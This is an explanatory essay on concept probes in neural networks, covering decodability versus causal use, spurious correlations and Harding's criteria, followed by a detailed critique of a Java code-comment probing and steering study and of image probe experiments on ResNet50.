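# Human Concepts and Neural Network Representations: What Concept Probes Can and Cannot Show

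## What it means to say that a network has a human concept

Concept probing methods test whether a neural network's internal activity tracks a distinction that people make. For example, people divide a program into working code and comments (notes for human readers, which the computer skips), a sentence into nouns and verbs, and a photograph into striped and plain surfaces. Each of these classes is a human category, or human concept, which people define in advance by a rule or by labelled examples. A language model usually receives no list of these categories. It learns to predict text, and any distinctions it draws are encoded in the numbers it computes. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human category from those numbers.

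The method matters because people use human categories to explain and monitor AI systems. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, interpreting an AI system means explaining what it is doing in terms that a human can understand. A monitor that flags false statements relies on a category, "false", that people brought to the network. If its probe responds to something else, the monitor will flag statements, or fail to flag them, for the wrong reason.

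### From text to a probe's score

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The line `total = 0; // reset` might become six tokens: "total", "=", "0", ";", "//" and "reset". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one token, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers.

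In most text generators, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers who want a single activation for a whole file therefore often take the one at the last token, as Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) did in *Inside Out* for Java files with and without comments.

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

P(concept) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h is the result of multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number b shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into about 0.88 and −2 into about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the human labels, without changing the network itself. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples not used in training.

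An activation with two entries is a point on a plane, and one with 5,000 entries is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. The points where the probe outputs exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary through that space, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation in the direction of w raises the score faster than moving it in any other direction. The length of w only determines how steeply the probability rises, so dividing w by its length removes that information and keeps the direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called this direction a concept activation vector. Such a vector need not correspond to a concept, since, as they pointed out, a randomly chosen set of images also yields one.

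### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a probe predicts very well whether a file of code has a comment in it, and someone reports that the model represents comments. That report could mean any of these:

- A probe can predict the category from activations on new examples. The category is decodable.
- The network's own later computation depends on the information. The information is used.
- The network itself groups inputs this way, whether or not anyone supplies labels.
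- The network's grouping covers the same cases as the human one. The degree of match is category alignment, which has nothing to do with the alignment of an AI's goals.

Decodability requires the least evidence. The probe must be accurate on new examples, and its accuracy must be compared with a control that shows how well it does when the category is absent, meaningless or unlearned. A probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label, so researchers introduced control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. Success with a *linear* probe is also evidence about the format of the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes a lot of further processing to read.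 A probe's failure is much weaker evidence. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child getting stuck doesn't show that an adult would.

To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond still wouldn't be using the word for anything.

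A probe sometimes detects information that the network itself makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study breaks the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns. It ranks the features by how closely they line up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random features.

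A network can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the network's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but activations at the same positions had no influence, probably because the network had already moved the information elsewhere. So the layer where probes score best may be a poor place to look for information the network uses.

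The gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovers relations between broader and narrower concepts from four language models. The directions it finds also control word predictions fairly well in two Llama models, but they control little in Qwen3 14B, where the relations are often just as readable. Networks can also encode properties that their task does not require, and in the controlled tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted such properties with high accuracy.

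The claim about the network's own grouping needs different evidence, because a probe is trained to fit a boundary to human labels and can find one even where the activations have no natural break. Given any activation that tracks height, a probe could learn to separate people above 180 cm from everyone else, though there is no natural break at 180 cm. Better evidence would come from clustering the activations without labels and checking whether commented files group together, or from showing that the network's later layers process those files in similar ways.

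Checking category alignment then means comparing the members of the network's category with those of the human one, case by case, with most attention to unusual cases. A category that matches the human concept of a comment should include a line of code that a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment, and exclude an English error message inside working code. A network might instead have a coherent category of "natural language in a code file", which includes error messages and most comments but excludes disabled code. A probe for comments would do well on ordinary files by reading that category.

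### A probe that scores 90% on the wrong thing

An incidental correlation is a link between a category and some other property of the examples that lets a probe succeed without detecting the category. *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines the related term "spurious" causally. A feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but the concept could be present without it.

Here is an invented case. A researcher tests a probe for "has a comment" on 200 files:

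| | Contains English prose | Contains no English prose |
|---|---|---|
| Has a comment | 92 | 8 |
| Has no comment | 12 | 88 |

The 8 files in the top row without prose contain only commented-out code, such as `// x = x + 1;`. The 12 files in the bottom row with prose contain messages to the user. Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the file contains English prose and 0 otherwise. The second is the file's length, which is unrelated to comments in these files. Training gives w = (4, 0) and b = −2, so the probe outputs sigmoid(2), or 0.88, for a file with prose and sigmoid(−2), or 0.12, for a file without it. The probe is right on 92 + 88 = 180 files, an accuracy of 90%, even though neither entry records whether a file has comments.

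A control with random labels would not catch this. The probe would fail on the random labels, as it should, and the 90% would look all the better. What catches it is a file in which comment and prose come apart:

`print("The file could not be opened. Please try again.")`

This file has no comment, and the probe gives it 0.88. A file whose only comment is `// x = x + 1;` gets 0.12. On a test set with 50 files of each of the four kinds in the table, accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance level.

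The concept activation vector has the same error as the probe. Scaled to length one, w becomes (1, 0), which is labeled "comment" but points only in the prose direction. If a researcher moves activations along this vector and the network's output changes, the experiment has shown that the network uses prose.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on prose even when the activation offers something better, and even under very favourable conditions. Their proof covers probes that training pushes towards the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Ordinary logistic probes approach the same solution if they train long enough on separable data.

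In a four-file example, the first entry of the activation measures comments and the second measures prose, with positive numbers meaning "present". The commented files sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the uncommented ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A clean probe, which uses only the sign of the first entry, classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies them correctly, with a margin of 1.41. Training selects the wider margin and so mixes in prose, even though the prose entry alone would misclassify two of the four files. A new commented file at (1, −2) then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the probe misses the comment. The theorem establishes only that the weight on the other feature is not zero, and how much harm that does depends on the data.

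Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The original probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, for some probes to below chance. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 50%. Scores below chance suggest that some probes were responding to something that adding "not" leaves unchanged, which would make them systematically misclassify the negated statements.

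Yetman argues that the successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if only through something correlated with it, and that brains work the same way. Cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, and the rest of the brain uses their firing as information about objects. This is a fair defence of the claim that the information is there, but it does not help anyone who wants to run the truth probe on new text, where the correlation may not hold.

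### Harding's three criteria, and a reply

Philosophers also question whether carrying information about something is enough to represent it. Baker and colleagues observe that if it were, a person's heart rate would represent that person's excitement. The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a network's activations on a task's inputs represent a property if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

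A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a category. The information that activations h carry about a category Z is H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about the category before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty left afterwards. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) is never smaller than the uncertainty left, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. A bad probe guarantees very little, but the activations may still carry more. The prose detector does provide information about whether a file is commented. With as many commented as uncommented files, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and knowing whether a file contains prose removes about 0.53 bits.

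The test for use is an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an intervention on singular and plural moves these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has affected a different property. Nobody can hold every other property fixed, and Harding expects some of the relevant ones to be "alien", with no obvious counterpart among existing concepts. For comments, English prose would be the first property to hold fixed.

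Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because BERT misrepresents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift BERT's activation towards "noun" and leave everything else unchanged. If the sentence's grammaticality score rises, the explanation gains support.

Yetman objects that tying the criteria to a single task makes them too narrow. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two places in the city. A representation should likewise help to explain behaviour across all the tasks to which the property matters, so Yetman asks for "robust" behaviour related to the property instead. Harding openly accepts that the criteria are relative to a task, because this makes them testable,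 and Yetman does not consider it a serious fault for that purpose. Yetman also concedes that whether behaviour counts as robust depends partly on the task and the environment, which brings the two positions closer. The objection limits what an experimenter can conclude. If an intervention on comments changes how a model translates code, the model uses the information in translation, but finding out whether it also does so when repairing bugs requires a separate experiment.

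Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. Success or failure in behaviour therefore doesn't show whether a representation is accurate. This counts against treating better output as proof that an error has been corrected. It counts less against requiring that error be possible, because without that requirement nothing would count as the network getting a file wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the view. The person reaches to the wrong side, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Correlation alone therefore gives no grounds for saying that the visual system misrepresents the scene.

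The same problem arises with the file containing the error message, whose activation falls on the "comment" side of the boundary. The network may have misclassified the message as a comment, or it may have correctly detected English prose, in which case the probe's label is wrong. The probe outputs 0.88 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about which files the network itself groups together.

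## Comments in Java code

Imani and colleagues presented a real version of the comment experiment at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. They trained probes for comments in Java files, pushed models' activations along the resulting vectors, and measured whether the models got better or worse at programming tasks. They conclude that models represent comments as a concept and different types of comment as distinct concepts, and that these concepts affect performance. The probes show that comments can be decoded from the activations, but the evidence that models represent the types as distinct concepts, or use any of these concepts, is much weaker than they suggest.

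Earlier work had shown that comments in a prompt can affect how well a model performs. According to Imani and colleagues, one group found that incorrect comments made models much worse at writing tests, while missing comments had little effect. Another found that most models understood long stretches of code better without comments. Those experiments changed the text the model received, whereas the new study tries to change only the model's internal "comment" category.

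It uses three models from the Qwen2.5 family, each with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers: a code model (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct), a generic model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and a reasoning model (QwQ-32B). To fit them on one graphics card, the researchers ran versions that store each weight in 4 bits.

### Files and their stripped copies

The training files came from the ten most-starred repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. For each Java file with comments, Imani and colleagues made a copy without them. They did the same for three types of comment:

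- A Javadoc starts with `/*`, ends with `*/` and spans several lines. (Java programmers normally use the name only for comments that start with `/**` and document a class or method.)
- An inline comment takes up a single line or the end of one.
- A multiline comment is a run of consecutive inline comments.

Each copy lacks only one type of comment, so a file stripped of its Javadocs keeps its inline comments. At every layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the activation at the file's last token. They sampled about 750 pairs of files per category, reserved half for testing, and trained on as few as seven or eight pairs and as many as about 375.

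The probe for comments in general needed very few examples. With 15 pairs, its median accuracy across the layers was above 90% in all three models, and in the reasoning model it reached 97% with the smallest training set. The Javadoc probe reached 96% in the code model with 76 pairs. Inline and multiline comments were harder to detect. With the smallest training set, the median was 52% for inline comments, barely above chance, and 63% for multiline comments. With the full training set, both reached 84%, about the same as the Javadoc probe with 15 pairs. The paper shows each type in only one representative model, apparently not the same one each time, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

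The paired design is a strength. Half the files have comments, so a probe that ignores them scores 50%. Both files in a pair contain the same code, so to do better the probe has to detect something that is removed along with the comments, rather than recognise projects or programming styles in which comments are common.

The general comment dataset may pool the Javadoc, inline and multiline datasets, in which case some of its "comment-free" copies could still contain comments of another type. It has 69,610 records, and the other three have 69,367 in total (34,476 Javadoc, 25,564 inline and 9,327 multiline). If those were all different files, almost no file would contain two types of comment, which is hard to believe because at least 216 of the study's 281 code-completion samples contain both Javadocs and inline comments.

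### Prose, comment marks and licence headers

Stripping comments also removes English prose and comment marks, and it makes the file shorter. Of these changes, length is the least plausible explanation, because the probe scores one file at a time and a long file without its comments is still longer than a short file with them.

A probe that detects comment marks would come fairly close to the human category, because in Java the marks are what make something a comment. It would classify commented-out code correctly but go wrong on a string such as `"http://example.com"`, where the two slashes don't start a comment. A probe that detects prose would go wrong more often, because it would miss commented-out code and label long error messages as comments. The study tests none of these cases, so its accuracies could come from detecting either comment marks or prose.

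Licence headers are a bigger problem. In its *ASF Source Header and Copyright Notice Policy*, the Apache Software Foundation tells projects to put the same notice, about 110 words long, in each source file, with a few exceptions. In a Foundation template, the notice is a block that starts with `/*`, ends with `*/` and has an asterisk at the start of each line, so it counts as a Javadoc under the study's definition.

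*Nirjas*, the FOSSology tool that extracted the comments, would not have separated Javadocs from licence headers. Its developers built it to help licence scanners find licence texts in source files. *A full report on my Google Summer of Code 2020 work with FOSSology*, by one of those developers, lists its comment types as single-line, multi-line, consecutive single lines, and comments after code on the same line. It has no separate type for Javadocs or licences. Imani and colleagues mention strict filtering to match their definitions, but not licence headers. Unless they removed the headers in a step they don't describe, the Javadoc probe could have scored well by detecting the Apache licence.

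This would explain why so few examples were enough, since the same 110 words would appear in the training and test files. It would also explain why Javadocs were easier than inline comments. Stripping a file's inline comments leaves the header in both copies, so detecting the header doesn't help distinguish them. But Javadocs are usually longer than inline comments, so their removal should be easier to detect even without the header. The accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

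A small test could show whether the Javadoc probe detects Javadocs or licence headers. It would use one set of files whose only comment is the licence header, and another set with Javadocs on their methods but no header. If the probe gives high scores to the first set and low scores to the second, it is detecting licence headers. The general comment probe needs the same test. A licence header is a comment, so a probe that detects only headers would be right about Apache files, but it might miss the comments in a student's homework.

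### Are the comment types distinct?

The claim that models distinguish types of comment rests on the accuracy of the separate probes. However, the Javadoc probe was tested only on separating files with Javadocs from the same files without them, not on separating Javadocs from inline comments.

Suppose the only relevant information in an activation were the number of words of comments in the file. A file with 200 words of Javadoc and 20 words of inline comments would have the value 220. Removing the Javadocs would reduce it to 20, and removing the inline comments would reduce it to 200. A Javadoc probe with a threshold of 100 could classify many such files correctly. An inline probe would need a threshold between 200 and 220, which would fail on most other files. A network that doesn't distinguish comment types could therefore still yield a good Javadoc probe and a worse inline probe. One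 number probably wouldn't give the inline probe 84% accuracy, but the example shows why accuracy on each type separately doesn't establish that the network represents the types as distinct.

Kim and colleagues described a suitable test when they introduced concept activation vectors. They noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often produce vectors that point in partly similar directions. To separate such concepts, they trained the classifier on one against the other, which gives a "relative" vector. For Java, the classifier would learn to distinguish files that contain only Javadocs from files that contain only inline comments, ideally with the same words in both. An even easier check, using the existing probes, is to see whether removing only the inline comments changes the Javadoc probe's output as much as removing only the Javadocs does. If so, the probe isn't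 specific to Javadocs.

### The same code under ten instructions

The researchers also used the probes to test whether a model's "comment" category is more active in some tasks than in others. They combined the same code samples with ten short instructions, such as a request to summarise the code or fix a bug, and averaged each probe's reading over all 64 layers. They report that summarisation activates the comment concepts most strongly and code completion most weakly.

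That summary is based on counts across twelve comparisons, one for each pairing of three models and four probes. Summarisation had the highest reading in five of them, and completion had the lowest in six. For the general comment probe, however, summarisation never had the highest reading. Code review had the highest in the code model (0.83) and the reasoning model (0.65), and vulnerability detection had the highest in the generic model (0.53), where summarisation had the lowest of the ten tasks (0.25).

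That 0.25 average is itself a problem, because the researchers chose these code samples for containing comments, so an accurate probe should read close to 1 whatever the instruction. The same model's inline-comment probe averaged higher, at 0.58 on summarisation, even though any code with an inline comment contains a comment. The two averages come from slightly different samples, but most of the code with any comment also has an inline comment.

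The probes were trained on bare Java files but are now applied to prompts that combine an instruction with code from other sources. This change of input probably accounts for much of the problem. If the probes partly detect Apache headers, that would add to it, because the code-refinement samples, for example, contain no Javadocs under the study's definition, and so no block-style headers.

The differences between tasks may therefore come from the wording of the instructions. An instruction can shift an activation towards or away from the probe's boundary without changing how the model handles comments. Imani and colleagues used one wording per task because earlier work had found that phrasing had little effect on model behaviour. A better control would be to run the same ten instructions on the stripped copies. If summarisation raised the reading by 0.2 both with and without comments in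 the code, the increase would not depend on the comments.

### Pushing an activation along the vector

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output. To "deactivate" the comment concept in a file that has comments, the procedure works through the layers in order:

1. Compute the probe's reading for the current layer's activation.
2. If the reading is above 0.01 and the layer's probe is accurate enough, shift the activation against the concept vector until the reading is exactly 0.01.
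3. Pass the result to the next layer and repeat.

The procedure activates the concept in a stripped file by shifting activations the other way until the probe's output reaches 0.99. The prompt text stays the same in both cases.

The size of the shift follows from the probe's formula. If v is w divided by its length |w|, then adding εv to an activation h changes the score w·h + b by ε|w|. For the probe to read p, the score must be ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.60 for 0.99 and −4.60 for 0.01. So:

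ε = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − (w·h + b)) / |w|

The invented prose detector with w = (4, 0) and b = −2 gives a reading of 0.88 for a file with prose, whose first entry is 1. Lowering the reading to 0.01 requires lowering that entry to −0.65, but files without prose have a 0 there. The shift therefore moves the activation past those of the files it is meant to resemble, into a region where no real file's activation lies. How often this happens with the Java probes depends on how confident they are about ordinary files, but a target as extreme as 0.01 makes it more likely. The model's later layers may respond to such an activation in ways that have nothing to do with comments.

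The researchers tried to limit side effects by using the smallest shift that reaches the target and by leaving out layers where the probe's accuracy was below 84%. They chose this cut-off because it was the lowest median accuracy for any category in any model, so each vector would apply in at least about half the layers. A probe with a median accuracy of 96% will pass the cut-off in more layers than one with a median of 84%, so Javadoc interventions probably changed more layers than inline ones.

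An accurate probe may not mark a good place to steer the model, either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked. Distance and probe accuracy are different measures, but both reflect how cleanly the examples separate.

### What happened to translation

In the translation task, models rewrote Java programs in Python, and a translation counted as successful if it produced the expected output. Results for C, C++ and Go are in the supplement. Imani and colleagues report relative changes, and their largest gain is 67%, for the generic model with the Javadoc concept deactivated. Only 12 of the 43 programs contain a Javadoc, and the model translated 3 of them correctly before the intervention and 5 after it. If each of those two changes were equally likely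 to be a gain or a loss, both would go in the same direction half the time.

The general comment vector applies to all 43 programs. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Model | With comments | With comments, concept deactivated | Comments stripped | Comments stripped, concept activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 22 | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| Generic | 17 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| Reasoning | 33 | 37 | 36 | 30 |

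If deactivating the concept made a model treat commented code as comment-free, its score should move towards its score on stripped code, and activating the concept should do the reverse. The reasoning model's results fit this. Stripping the comments raised its score by 3 programs, deactivating the concept raised it by 4, and activating the concept in stripped code lowered it by 6.

The other two models don't fit this pattern. The code model did slightly worse without comments, but deactivating the concept made it slightly better. The generic model did about equally well with and without comments, and it gained 4 programs whether the researchers activated or deactivated the concept. The generic model improved in all eight of its Python comparisons, four with a concept activated and four with one deactivated, and the code model improved in seven of eight.

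Both directions may help simply because a moderate push in many directions changes which programs the model happens to get right. It is also possible that the words in comments distract a model from the code, while a general state of "this code has documentation" makes it more careful, but that explanation is more complicated and nothing in the study tests it.

The reasoning model's good fit is uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once, at temperature 0.6, a setting that makes the model choose words partly at random. Some of its gains and losses would therefore have appeared even without an intervention. (The paper's section on threats to validity gives temperature 0 for all runs, but the set-up section gives 0.6 for this model.)

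A net change of six programs is less likely to be chance. If exactly six programs changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, the probability that all six would change in the same direction is 1 in 32. But other programs may have changed in both directions and cancelled out, and the Python results alone contain 24 comparisons, so one or two results of this size wouldn't be surprising.

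In code completion, the sample is larger and most of the effects are smaller. The biggest loss from deactivation, 15%, is a fall from 13 to 11 exact matches out of 97. The code model shows a more convincing effect, with exact matches falling from 36 to 29 out of 281 when the general comment concept was activated in stripped code. But the Javadoc and multiline vectors also reduced them to 29, and the inline vector reduced them to 28. If the model treated these as distinct concepts, one would expect their effects to differ more. The best evidence for distinct types comes from the reasoning model, which is again the one with random sampling. Activating the multiline concept there raised the number of completions with the right identifiers from 66 to 78, while the general and Javadoc vectors did not change it.

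### The 90% loss

The largest effect in the paper comes from code refinement, in which a model revises code in response to a reviewer's feedback. For the 17 snippets with multiline comments, deactivating the multiline concept reduced the reasoning model's BLEU score from 70.57 to 6.90, a loss of 90%. BLEU measures how many short token sequences in the output also appear in the reference answer. A drop this large suggests the model could hardly write usable code any more.

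The trimmed BLEU score, which is calculated after removing irrelevant material from around the code, instead rose from 72.44 to 82.23. So the model's code matched the reference slightly better than before, but the model surrounded it with a lot of other text. If that text matched nothing in the reference, the whole output must have been about 82.23/6.90, or roughly 12, times as long as the relevant part. The number of exact matches didn't change in any condition, which suggests that there were few or none to begin with.

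The general comment vector produced similar results on the full set of 81 snippets:

| Model | BLEU, deactivated | Trimmed BLEU, deactivated | BLEU, activated | Trimmed BLEU, activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70.47 → 45.90 | 81.04 → 81.85 | 57.53 → 44.79 | 62.90 → 81.94 |
| Generic | 82.76 → 66.28 | 86.69 → 81.13 | 62.93 → 68.61 | 64.71 → 82.26 |
| Reasoning | 72.89 → 8.34 | 77.81 → 77.93 | 59.82 → 7.00 | 61.05 → 55.21 |

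BLEU fell by 89% when the researchers steered the reasoning model away from "comment" and by 88% when they steered it towards "comment". An intervention on comments should not have the same effect in both directions. Harding's test for use requires the output to change in an expected way, and nobody would expect a model to become wordy both when the comment concept is strengthened and when it is weakened. Most likely, steering disrupted whatever limits the model's answer to code. This matters to anyone building a tool that relies on steering, but it doesn't show that the comment concept helps or harms refinement.

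The last column contains the strongest evidence for the paper's view. Stripping the comments lowered trimmed BLEU by 18 points for the code model and 22 for the generic model, and activating the concept restored nearly all of the loss, as one would expect if the vector stood in for the missing comments. But deactivating the concept in commented code should then have produced a similar drop, and it lowered the generic model's score by fewer than 6 points and the code model's not at all. Trimming may also favour longer outputs, since it discards the surplus and leaves more text in which to find a match. The actual outputs would help to decide between these explanations, as would a push in a direction unrelated to comments.

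### Random directions

Imani and colleagues considered using random perturbations as a control but left them out. They wrote that "employing random perturbations as baselines is unnecessary" because two earlier papers had shown that concept vectors reliably steer language models.

One of those papers, *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024), ran the control itself. It found a direction that made models follow instructions more often and compared it with random directions. The random directions lowered the success rate in all four models, in Phi-3 from 0.71 to 0.63, while the learned direction raised it. That comparison is a large part of why the result is convincing, but a different concept in different models still needs its own control. If anything, the comparison makes the Java results harder to interpret, because it shows that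 adding an arbitrary direction can lower a model's performance by several points. The losses in completion and refinement might be due to this effect alone.

The basic control replaces the real shift with a random vector of the same length. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with typically only about 1/√5000, or 1.4%, of its length along that direction. The control would therefore disturb the model by the same amount but hardly change the probe's reading. If translation still improved, the improvement didn't come from the comment concept. If it didn't improve, that would be evidence that the concept vector's direction matters, not just its length.

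One random direction could be unusual, so it is better to use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each matched in length to the steering vector, and subtracts their effect from the vector's own. The choice of random directions made little difference there. In one answer format, for example, the average standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 for all five. In the Java study, testing five directions for each of three models and three tasks, with and without comments in the code, would have meant 90 additional runs. The authors had ruled out a 360-run plan as too expensive.

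Random directions are a weak control, however, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a push along a direction with little variation may do little. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two harder controls. One picks random directions from among the eight along which the activations vary most. The other takes the pairs of examples used to build the steering vector, randomly chooses which member of each pair counts as positive, and averages the resulting differences. For the Java probes, this would mean swapping the labels "commented" and "stripped" in about half the pairs and training the probe again. The new vector would come from the same files and procedure, but it would no longer point consistently towards comments. It may still overlap with the real vector by chance, so researchers should measure the overlap before interpreting an effect similar to the real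 vector's.

Shuffled labels also address a weakness in the original method. Kim and colleagues trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random examples, and screened out meaningless vectors by using a t-test to check that the results were consistent. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that this test gave a false positive in 100% of cases, because it underestimates how much meaningless vectors vary. The paper replaces it with a test that shuffles the labels repeatedly and checks whether the real vector differs clearly from the shuffled ones. The Java study uses neither test.

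None of these controls would separate the effect of comments from the effect of what usually accompanies them. A vector that points towards English prose, or towards the Apache licence, could outperform every random direction and every set of shuffled labels. To rule out these alternatives, the researchers would need a vector for each, for example one trained on files with and without long error messages and another on files with and without a licence header. There would be good reason to attribute the effect to comments only if the comment vector changed translation in a way that those two did not.

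## Objects in photographs

A researcher can test whether a probe detects a concept or only the things that usually accompany it by separating the two. With photographs, one way is to cut out a horse and paste it onto a beach. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke did this for 148 kinds of object in *Probing the Probes*, published in November 2025, along with several other tests. Their experiments are good evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what it detects. They also suggest that much of a typical probe's accuracy comes from incidental correlations, but they don't establish how much.

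The network is ResNet50, a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. At the probed layer, it represents an ordinary photograph as a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 2,048 numbers at each, or 100,352 numbers in total. The test photographs came from Broden, a dataset that Bau, Zhou and colleagues built for *Network Dissection* (2017) by merging several labelled image collections. Its object labels mark the exact pixels each object covers.

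Each probe was trained on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. With only 100 examples of about 100,000 entries each, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, and all 148 probes classified their training images perfectly.

### Training on another probe's mistakes

For a category such as "horse", the main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a standard probe on photographs with and without horses.
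2. Run it on more horse-free photographs and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing a horse.
3. Train a new "false-positive probe" to separate those 50 mistakes from 50 ordinary horse-free photographs.
4. Test both probes on new photographs with correct labels.

Across the 148 categories, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%, even though the false-positive probes had no examples of the object in their training data. The two probes' vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from incidental correlations.

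However, the 50 mistakes aren't a random sample of horse-free photographs. The standard probe selected them by its score, so any information about horses in that score affected the selection. Suppose an activation has a single entry, which measures only horses, with some noise. Its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for photographs with a horse and on −1 for those without. A probe with its threshold at 0 is right 84% of the time. Its false positives are the horse-free photographs with values above 0, which average 0.53. A new probe trained to separate these from ordinary horse-free photographs might put its threshold halfway between 0.53 and −1, at −0.24. If it were then used to separate photographs with horses from those without, it would be right 83% of the time. The false-positive probe does almost as well as the standard one here, even though the activation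 contains no incidental correlation.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) found a similar effect in whole networks. Wallace trained a network on small photographs in ten classes until it reached 63.1% accuracy on test images, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it labeled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test images, where guessing would give 10%. In a reply published with the article, the researchers whose work had prompted it pointed out that wrong labels can also pass on background cues. If a network associates green with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a network trained on that label will learn the same association. Accuracy after such training therefore doesn't show which kind of information the labels passed on.

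The cosine similarity of 0.62 is also less striking than it looks, because the study's pseudocode gives both probes the same 50 negative images. Suppose a simple probe's vector runs from the average negative activation to the average positive one. Even if the activations were pure noise, two such vectors with different positives but the same negatives would have a similarity of about 0.5. Real activations contain more than noise, which should reduce this effect, but the comparison with "sink" and "toilet" is only fair if those probes also shared their negatives. A better baseline would be a probe trained to separate 50 random horse-free photographs from the same 50 negatives. Its accuracy should be about 50%, and its similarity to the standard probe would show how much the shared images contribute.

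Some of the false positives may be correct detections of unlabelled objects. Broden's source collections have different kinds of labels, so Bau and colleagues tested each concept only on images with labels of the same type, such as object labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't mention such a filter. Without one, a photograph with an unlabelled car could count as car-free, and the "car" probe would be marked wrong for detecting the car.

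The mistakes also differ in kind. In the examples the study shows, the false positives for "building" suggest that the probe responds to sky, which is incidental to being a building. Those for "dog" suggest that the probe responds to features of living animals. Because every dog is an animal, a "dog" probe that responds to all animals has learned part of the concept, though it is too broad.

A probe can score 74% without having learned to tell the object from the things a standard probe confuses with it, so accuracy is an unreliable measure. But it doesn't follow that 24 of the standard probes' 31 points above chance come from incidental correlations, because some of the 24 may come from the object itself.

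### Horses on new backgrounds

Replacing the background is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the object, and measured accuracy again:

| Probe | Original photographs | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 55% |
| Standard, same weights at every position | 85% | 57% |
| Segmentation | 63% | 59% |
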